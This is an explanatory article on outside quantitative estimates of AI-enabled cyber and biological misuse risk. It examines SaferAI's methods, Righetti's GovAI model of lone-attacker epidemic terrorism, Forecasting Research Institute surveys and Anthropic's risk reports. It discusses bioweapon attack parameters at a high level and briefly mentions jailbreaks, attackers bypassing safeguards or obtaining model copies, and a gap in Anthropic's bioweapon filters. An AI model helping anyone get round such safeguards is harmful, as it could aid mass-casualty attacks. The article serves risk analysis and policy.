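# Outside estimates of AI misuse risk: quantitative models of cyber and biological harm built without the developers

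## What a misuse risk model is and what outsiders cannot see

A misuse risk model is a structured account of how people could use an AI system to cause harm, with an estimate of how likely and how large the harm would be. Most such work covers cyberattacks and biological attacks, and focuses on the most capable ("frontier") language models, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers or checking who its users are.

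Since 2024, nonprofits, universities and government bodies have tried to produce outside estimates of the same risks, meaning risk figures from a body other than the developer. They work from published test results, past attacks and expert judgement, without most of what the developer knows about its own system. How much this limits them depends on which numbers a risk estimate needs, and test scores supply fewer of those numbers than one might think.

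### From a test score to a risk figure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) or an uplift trial, which compares people who have the AI with people who do not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes an uplift trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could search the internet, while the test group had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, against 25% for the control group, a ratio of 2.53. All the participants still made critical errors.

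That is a big effect on a written plan, but it does not show how much likelier an attack has become. Anthropic concedes that such results are hard to translate into the help a real attacker would get over months of work. The company does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Even without these problems, the trial would help estimate only an attacker's chance of success. Risk also depends on how many people want to attack, how often they try and how much damage a successful attack does.

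The usual way to put these together is a product:

*expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success*

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, build their models from these four factors in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Biological models split the product into different factors. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

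An invented example shows how the product behaves. Suppose that 20 criminal groups practise one kind of extortion against companies:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$20 million** | **$60 million** |

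The first column is the baseline, and the difference between the columns is the uplift. The second column is $40 million a year higher, which is triple the baseline, although no single factor more than doubles. The number of attempts changes the most, and a benchmark of hacking skill does not measure it.

The probability of success is usually a product too. Say that a group gets into the company's systems 40% of the time, then stays unnoticed 25% of the time, then collects payment 40% of the time, which makes 4%. If AI raises the first of these to 50%, the whole goes to 5%. A benchmark on breaking into systems bears on that first step and has little to offer on the other two. (Where attackers have two independent routes to the same goal, the chances combine as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so two routes that each work 40% of the time give 64%.)

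Two estimates of uplift can differ a lot even when the estimators agree on the facts, because uplift depends on the baseline and estimators choose different ones. SaferAI's baseline is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. In Anthropic's trial, it was a person with an internet connection. Anthropic's report also rates the risk that its models add to the risk from other companies' models. By that standard, a developer that releases the second of two equally capable models may add almost no risk, even if AI as a whole has tripled the damage.

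### Asking experts

Nobody has good data for most of these factors, so modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking people who know the field to estimate probabilities or quantities. A common form is the Delphi study, which runs in rounds. Experts answer alone, see and discuss each other's answers, and then revise their own.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot of this kind for a single step, the creation of malware by a criminal group. The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that lists the fastest human team's time for each. The experts saw five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest exercise an AI model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that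 model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Their estimates rose from a given baseline of 25% to 30–35% for the models of that time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

This does turn a test score into a term of a risk model, but with little evidence behind it. Seven experts answered every question, their answers varied widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The experts were also told to assume that the criminals already had full use of the model, either by bypassing its safeguards or by obtaining a copy. The chance that criminals gain such access is a separate factor, which the pilot left out and on which the developer has the best evidence.

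Asking experts about each factor, instead of the total, may produce better estimates. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a standard textbook for this finding, though it notes that the underlying studies are old and may not carry over to AI. Splitting the total also lets the modeller see which factor the risk comes from. Murray and colleagues describe a drawback in their methodology. An expert who judges a whole step draws on a sense of all the ways it could happen, and some of those ways are lost when the step is split. Each expert may also picture a different mechanism behind the same piece, so the combined numbers may not match any attack that anyone had in mind.

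### Why medians do not multiply

Experts in these studies give a range as well as a best guess. A 90% interval is the range that the expert believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The modeller then has to carry these ranges through the multiplication, because multiplying only the middle values can give a badly wrong result.

The invented baseline has 20 groups making 5 attempts each, or 100 attempts a year. Suppose now that the probability of success could be 3%, 4% or 20%, and the damage per success $4 million, $5 million or $50 million, with all values equally likely and the two factors independent. Multiplying the 100 attempts by the median probability (4%) and the median damage ($5 million) gives the same $20 million a year as before. But the nine possible combinations give annual damage, in millions of dollars, of 12, 15, 16, 20, 80, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000. Their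 median is $80 million, four times the figure from multiplying the medians, and their mean is $177 million.

The gap arises because the high values are proportionally much further from the middle than the low ones. If the low values were further out instead, multiplying the medians would overshoot. If the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the product of the medians equals the median of the product. For means, the same holds whenever the factors are independent, whatever their distributions.

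Models with many factors and continuous ranges have too many combinations to list, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one random value for each factor, multiplies them, stores the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle of the stored results is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the 90% interval. Murray and colleagues draw probabilities from a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as dollars they use a related distribution called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Each run uses one expert's estimates for all the factors, so that it represents a view someone actually holds.

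Readers often cannot reproduce a simulated result from the central values in a table. Righetti puts the current chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15% a year, and the deaths in such an epidemic at 2.5 million. Multiplying these gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the report's central figure is about 2,000, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000.

Simulation does not correct mistakes in a model's structure. If a high chance of success and high damage always went together in the invented example, only three outcomes would remain ($12 million, $20 million and $1 billion), and the mean would rise from $177 million to $344 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which does not model how easier attacks should attract more attackers. They also expect to underestimate the total where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, because their experts' ranges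 describe uncertainty about the average attack.

### What is public and what is internal

Outsiders can draw on benchmark scores, incident reports, the historical record and system cards, which developers publish with a model to report their tests and safety findings. SaferAI relies mainly on benchmarks because they are cheap and allow comparison across models. Uplift trials are expensive and go out of date with the next model, and there are still too few reports of incidents involving AI for statistical analysis. Cybercrime has a long historical record, but for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks mostly sets an upper limit on the baseline.

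Internal evidence, which only the developer holds, includes tests on models without safeguards, records of what users ask for, data on how often safeguards fail, and unreleased models. Developers make some of this public, in the amount and form they choose. For example, the published scores from the uplift trial above are for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model when the report came out. Similarly, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes some of the misuse cases that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Selected cases are good evidence that a type of attack happens, but readers cannot calculate a rate from them.

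Safeguard failures are even harder to see from outside. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters were missing from the company's exchanges with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and no benchmark could have revealed it. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier either, despite its access to internal evidence, as the blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's February report therefore unknowingly described the safeguards too favourably.

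The same August report disclosed "Model 2", an internal system that seems stronger than anything Anthropic sells. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company does not plan to release it. Outsiders cannot run benchmarks on it. This probably matters less for misuse than the filters did, as long as the public cannot use the model either.

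Developers share some information with a few chosen reviewers but not with the public. Anthropic blacked out parts of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) because they could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive, but it showed the full version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers are also missing some of the information that outside modellers lack. Righetti rates the public evidence on attackers' intent as weak and suggests that national security agencies may have private data on it.

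### Figures, ratings and threshold decisions

Checking an outsider's number against the developer's assessment requires knowing whether that assessment is a figure, a rating or a threshold decision. A figure, such as $60 million a year, can be compared with another figure and can turn out wrong. A rating is a word such as "low". A threshold decision is a finding that a model has, or may have, reached a level of ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards.

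Developers have mostly published ratings and threshold decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophes involving known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. Verbal ratings like these are hard to test because the risk can change a lot while the rating stays the same. In the invented example, annual damage could triple under the same rating.

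Anthropic's August report comes closer to a formula, though for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It multiplies the probability of a problem by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that countermeasures fail to stop. But the report gives these terms values such as "low" and "somewhat low", as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* shows. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons is less formal. The report does not include cyberattacks among its core threat models, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so it does not have even a verbal rating to compare with an outside estimate of cyber damage.

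Threshold decisions are more definite, but they concern what a model is able to do. Murray and colleagues contrast them with aviation, where the American regulator limits the risk itself by capping the most dangerous kinds of failure at one per billion flight hours. Threshold decisions also do not always follow from a measurement. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out the need for them, although the uplift trial result of 2.53 was below the company's listed threshold of 2.8 for that test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), was still urging Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable.

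The developers' documents do contain some numbers. OpenAI's framework, as Righetti cites it, sets "severe harm" at $100 billion, which helps an outsider judge the size of a catastrophe but not its likelihood. Anthropic's February report says that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the chance of a chemical or biological attack, and its footnote cites Righetti's outside estimate as the source.

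## GovAI's estimate of epidemic terrorism by lone attackers

The outside estimate in Anthropic's footnote covers only what Righetti calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". In such an attack, one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and start an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes larger groups, state programmes and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax.

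Righetti models epidemics because contagious viruses can kill far more people than most other biological weapons. The biological terrorist attacks on record between 1970 and 2019 killed only nine people. He focuses on lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their chances more than those of a well-funded team that may already have the specialists it needs. Because the model leaves out all other routes to harm, he suggests reading its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

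### Three thresholds

Righetti says lone attackers face three main difficulties: laboratory skill, planning an attack, and knowing which pathogens could cause an epidemic. He sets a capability threshold for each, defined as a test result that would show AI removes much of the difficulty.

The laboratory threshold is defined by a randomised trial in which a hundred people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics have three months to make a virus as complex as influenza. The control group can use the internet and AI models of 2023, while the test group has the best models of early 2026, in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions. The threshold is met if the test group's success rate is ten percentage points higher. The uplift is therefore relative to 2023's AI, and the results describe AI without safeguards, which Righetti calls "pre-mitigation".

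AI crosses the planning threshold if AI-assisted plans average 7 out of 9 when scored by judges appointed by the US national security community. In an earlier study, teams with only internet access scored 3.5. A similar panel decides whether AI has crossed the pathogen threshold. Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI has crossed the laboratory and planning thresholds, and a more severe scenario adds the pathogen threshold.

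All of this is hypothetical, so Righetti does not need to know what any actual AI model can do. A developer that had run the trial could put its own result into the risk model.

### Where the numbers come from

The model multiplies six parameters. Righetti estimates most of them separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, for science graduates and for everyone else with enough money to try. An arrow in the table marks a value he changes for the main scenario.

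| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
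| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The number of people is the best-supported figure. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 annual cohorts (after discounting older graduates), by the 60% who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. That gives about 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

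There is also good data on deaths, from natural pandemics. Most of the estimates he compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of that average comes from a small chance of more than 100 million deaths. Without such extremes, the range falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about the chance of laboratory success. Some thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He draws on an earlier assessment by 12 experts, who gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. He also uses a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), in which the median answers imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. As a rough check,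 he looks at error rates in other technical work. A procedure with 14 difficult steps, each with the 3% error rate of surgery, would succeed 65% of the time (0.97¹⁴).

This parameter also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti concludes that about half of those still trying give up with each doubling of time, based on terrorist case studies, the survey, and data on diets and New Year's resolutions. Of the people who put in one month, 32% would reach three months and 8% a year. The few who persist for at least six months account for about 85% of the science graduates' chance of success, so AI would have to speed up the work a lot to make a difference to those who give up sooner.

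Righetti uses comparable plots to estimate the chance of overcoming practical obstacles, including detection by the police. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. He takes plots against American presidents as a lower bound (2 of 32 since the Second World War injured their target) and elaborate heists as an upper bound (18 of 23 succeeded). He then adjusts his estimate upwards because someone who can do the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter.

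Willingness to try is the hardest parameter to estimate. Past cases in which a science graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon suggest a rate of 0.01 per million people a year, while attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest 0.1. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 is between the two. He treats the survey as an upper bound because some answers seem unreasonably high to him.

At a rate of 0.03 per million, 20 million science graduates would make 0.6 serious attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years, nearly all of them by people who would fail. The record contains about two comparable cases. Righetti argues that public records miss many plots. For the poison ricin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some experts told him that the true number of people with such intentions is above 10. A ninefold undercount is therefore possible, but the parameter then depends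 mostly on a guess about unrecorded plots.

Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that some known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He keeps most of his reasoning private because it is sensitive, and he relies heavily on confidential conversations with experts, so readers cannot check one of the estimate's most important numbers.

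### Recomputing the results

Righetti's simulation gives a 0.15% annual probability of an epidemic at baseline (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI passes the laboratory and planning thresholds, the probability rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and deaths rise from about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

Anyone who tries to check these figures against his summary table runs into a labelling problem. The table describes the row on practical obstacles as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". But his chapter on the parameters has nearly the same numbers under the heading of operational success, and his instructions to reviewers describe the parameter as the chance of not being caught. The arithmetic also favours reading the row as the share who get through:

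| | Capable people, baseline | Annual probability, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Annual probability, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row read as share stopped | 278,000 | 0.17% | 2.8 million | 2.4% |
| Row read as share who get through | 152,000 | 0.17% | 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| Same reading, with the chapter's values | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1.1 million | 1.1% |
| Righetti's simulation | 89,000 | 0.15% | 981,000 | 1.05% |

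The baseline probability fits both readings by coincidence, because the two errors in the wrong reading cancel: it makes PhDs less dangerous and everyone else more so. The numbers of capable people do not match under the wrong reading, and neither does the probability with AI. The chapter's values are 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other groups, where the summary table has 67% and 33%. (The chapter's text also gives 50% for people who could do the laboratory work, which does not fit the results.)

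The remaining gap arises mainly because Righetti's results are medians of 100,000 simulated runs, while some of his inputs are means. A lognormal distribution with an interval from 0.1 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so his 2.5 million must be close to a mean. Similarly, 26% is the median of a lognormal range from 10% to 70%, and 33% is close to its mean. Rounding adds a little to the gap, since the chapter puts laboratory success for the "others" at 0.05%, which the summary table shows as 0.1%.

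Righetti calls 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but these are medians, and an expected value is a mean. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times higher, or about 8,000 and 57,000 deaths a year. Someone weighing the cost of safeguards against lives saved would normally want the means.

### What drives the increase

The sevenfold rise in probability comes from three changes. With the chapter's values, the trial result raises the figure for science graduates from 1% to 11%, which increases the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that an AI able to help graduates would help the other two groups, which brings it to 0.68%. Finally, he doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, because people who know that AI improves their chances may be more tempted, and this brings it to 1.1%. In this order, the trial result accounts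 for about a third of the increase and the assumption about temptation for almost half.

AI's help with planning is half of the scenario, but it adds nothing to these numbers. Righetti leaves the row on practical obstacles unchanged, reasoning that two effects roughly cancel. AI makes planning easier, but the people who need it to succeed in the laboratory are less exceptional than those who could succeed without it.

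The ten points from the trial may also be too many. Righetti adds them in full to the success rate of all science graduates who would try, but he estimates that only about a third of them would keep going for the three months that the trial lasts. Those who continue for longer might gain more than ten points, which would partly offset this.

In his sensitivity tests, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

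In the more severe scenario, AI also helps to identify pathogens. Righetti keeps the number of capable people the same but raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the deaths to 10 million. This gives an annual probability of 1.3% and about 52,000 deaths a year (4,000 to 985,000).

### What the reviewers' agreement shows

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each reviewer read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, then entered their own ranges in a web calculator that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had built for the model. They also gave overall estimates, which could differ from the calculator's results. The instructions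 included a warning that long chains of factors tend to produce totals that are too low, and listed familiar small probabilities for comparison, such as the one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a year. Afterwards, the reviewers saw each other's answers and could revise their own.

Their median estimates were 0.1% a year at baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI past the laboratory and planning thresholds (0.1% to 3.3%). For deaths they gave 2,000 and 8,000 a year. (The abstract by Righetti on GovAI's website also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but as the author's own conclusion, so it probably dates from an earlier version.)

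That is close to Righetti's result. Eleven informed people spent about five hours each on his evidence, and their median estimate stayed within a factor of ten of his, which gives his estimate some support. But they started from his numbers, and people tend to stay near the first number they see. Righetti acknowledges this as a tradeoff of giving reviewers more information. The agreement is also only between medians. Some individual ranges did not overlap at all, and two medians can easily be close when the intervals cover a factor of a hundred.

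The larger survey is a better test because its respondents had not seen Righetti's figures. Their median estimate was about 0.3% a year, though for a category that includes laboratory accidents. The survey is only partly independent of his estimate, since he used it to set some of his parameters.

The reviewers also agreed less about uplift than about the level of risk. The six experts' median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while Righetti's rose sevenfold. Their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. One reviewer left the willingness parameter unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative, and two others made the same point. Righetti's increase would be much smaller if that parameter were not raised.

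### The $100 billion comparison

To judge whether the increase is large enough to matter, Righetti compares it with the $100 billion level for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the American disaster agency FEMA, so the 12,000 additional deaths a year come to $105 billion. He estimates lost economic output at $0.57 million per death, which would add only about $7 billion.

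The match is inexact. As Righetti quotes it, the framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". It lists deaths separately from economic damage, so Righetti himself chose to convert them into dollars. The definition also seems to describe the size of a single disaster, while his $105 billion is an average over many years, most of them probably without an epidemic. Every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people and would count as severe harm with or without AI, but AI changes how likely an epidemic is.

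Even as a yearly average, the figure can fall above or below the limit. The difference between the reviewers' medians is 6,000 deaths, or about $53 billion. Using means instead of Righetti's medians gives over $400 billion. The comparison can show that the risk is on the order of $100 billion a year, but it is too rough to determine whether AI has crossed the limit.

Righetti's policy advice does not depend on the exact figure. He thinks AI at this level would need targeted safeguards, and compares them to mandatory seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them. He also places the results on the British government's national risk scale, where the epidemic moves into a more worrying category.

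### The case against putting numbers on terrorism

Analysts argued about quantifying terrorism long before language models existed. In 2011, Brown and Cox published *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*. Part of the objection is that such attacks are rare. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, pointed out that checking forecasts of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy. Decades without an attack would fit both a forecast of one attack every hundred years and a forecast of one every thousand. Righetti himself notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions.

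Terrorists also make choices, unlike storms or failing machines. Their methods come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. News coverage can inspire imitators. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success is also less likely to start than someone who expects three months of work for a 20% chance. A fixed rate of attempts based on history doesn't account for these effects, and multiplying it by a separate success rate wrongly assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on the chance of success.

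Righetti accepts much of the criticism. He follows earlier authors who recommend "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines numbers with a written discussion of the threat, and he keeps the model simple so that readers can see its assumptions. He argues that people have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that much writing on terrorism makes predictions too vague to use or check. With numbers, two experts can identify which premise they disagree on. Readers can also enter their own assumptions into the web calculator and see how much the result changes.

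This is a good reason to build the model but a weaker reason to rely on its central figure. At baseline, the upper end of the interval is about 18 times the lower end for the number of capable people, 70 times for the probability of an epidemic and 240 times for deaths.

The objection affects the sevenfold increase less than it affects the estimated levels of risk. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the same with and without AI, so an error in it cancels out of the ratio, as does an error in willingness that affects all groups equally. The ratio depends mainly on how much AI improves laboratory success, which a trial could measure, and on how many more people would try. But the ratio alone is not enough to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Multiplying the baseline interval by seven gives an annual risk of anywhere from 0.14% to almost 10%.

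## The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and human-caused epidemics

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which applies forecasting methods to policy questions, published the larger survey that Righetti co-authored and drew on. Righetti built his own estimate from separate factors, whereas experts in the survey estimated the total risk directly, then estimated it again assuming that AI had passed a particular test.

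Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked participants to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants also estimated this probability for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability.

### The experts' answers

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and some other AI capabilities had effects of similar size. At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once in 67. For someone whose own estimates were 0.3% and 1.5%, the 1.2-point increase would mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average.

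The median estimate can rise fivefold even if most experts expect a much smaller increase in risk. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 2% to 3%. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, but two of the three experts raised their own estimates by half or less.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no figures for them. The error bars in its chart of the experts' answers are 95% confidence intervals for the median, which can be narrow even when individual experts disagree widely. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters, who disagreed widely.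 A quarter of them answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

According to Williams and colleagues, 78% of the experts in the 2025 survey had a doctorate, mostly in biology or medicine, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the researchers told the roughly 1,500 experts they invited to expect five to fifteen hours of work, so only about 3% took part. People who already worried about engineered epidemics were probably more willing to commit that much time, which would raise the median.

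Because the survey also counts laboratory accidents, its fivefold rise is hard to compare with the sevenfold rise in Righetti's model. If accidents made up half of the 0.3% and AI had no effect on them, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.35%, or ninefold.

### What would bring the risk down

To test countermeasures, Williams and colleagues used a different scenario, in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. At 50%, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. The experts then assumed that two kinds of measures were in place:

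- All frontier models have to be proprietary, so that nobody can download them and remove their safeguards, and developers protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and look for suspicious orders.

With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. Together, they also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

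No single developer could claim this reduction for its own model, because the package depends on laws that bind its competitors and the DNA companies. The experts also had to guess how well the safeguards would work. Outsiders can look up whether a country requires DNA screening, but they cannot easily tell whether a company's filters work, as the gap in Anthropic's filters showed.

### Linking a forecast to a public test

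Outsiders can update the main forecast more easily because it depends on a test result. The experts estimated in advance how high the risk would be if AI passed the test. Once somebody shows that a model has passed, anyone can replace the 0.3% estimate with the 1.5% one, without a new survey or the developer's files.

The two numbers also imply something about how likely the experts thought a pass was. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average of the two possible cases:

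*P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic if pass) + P(no pass) × P(epidemic if no pass)*

The scenarios assumed that AI would reach the required result in the first quarter of 2026. The median answers were 0.3% for the overall risk and 1.5% for the risk if AI did so. An expert who gave both answers must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of reaching that result by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

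Righetti's thresholds are also conditions of this kind, but checking his laboratory threshold takes a three-month trial with a hundred people. A written test is much cheaper, and outsiders can repeat it for each newly released model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The condition in the survey used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), its creators came from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

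The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test on a newer AI model, describes a version with 279 questions. Of these, 172 require interpreting an image and 107 are text only. Human experts got only 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

In the survey, AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than the average expert's score. After collecting the forecasts, Williams and colleagues ran a study with SecureBio to measure how well such teams do. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. The researchers think AI had probably also met another of their conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

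The forecasters were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months. AI had already been improving quickly on this material. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period. By the end, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists, so the best model at the start must have scored less than half as high as they did. Justen tested released models, so the forecasters' mistake does not seem to come from a lack of access to developers' internal evidence.

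The *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that by the winter of 2025–26, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperformed human experts on the test. This limits how much more the test can contribute to a risk estimate, because the survey has one figure for AI that matches the top team but no higher figure for AI that far outperforms it.

### Whether the risk is now 1.5%

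Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%. They misjudged when AI would pass the test, but they could still be right about the risk after a pass. Both judgements probably depend on how hard they think the test is, though. An expert who expects a pass after 2030 may imagine that an AI passing in early 2026 would be far ahead in other ways too, such as guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. Part of the 1.5% would then come from abilities that o3 did not demonstrate by passing.

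The answers about influenza give another reason for doubt. An AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus seems much more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, so the experts should have given it a far higher risk. Instead, their median estimate was 1.25% for the influenza scenario and 1.5% for the written test. The small difference may well be noise in a group of 46. The experts may have treated both conditions as signs of a generally dangerous AI without distinguishing much between them.

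The follow-up by Parry and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against simply switching to 1.5%. They surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, months after o3 had matched the virologists. Their definition of an epidemic was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but it should have been near 1.5% if experts updated as the 2025 survey suggests.

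The two results may differ because some of the new respondents did not know that AI had passed the test, while others expected developers' safeguards to hold. The group also had a different mix of people. Still, the result shows that a conditional forecast does not reliably predict what forecasters will think once the condition comes true. An outsider who had switched to 1.5% would have had an estimate five times the new median.

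### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The follow-up also asked the forecasters for a prediction that could be checked within months. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
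| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. In 2025 they had expected it to take years to match virologists on a written test, and now they expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Both errors make sense if the test is easier for AI than the forecasters thought, and an AI that passes it helps novices less than they thought. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, similarly reports a gap between computer-based benchmarks and real-world usefulness.

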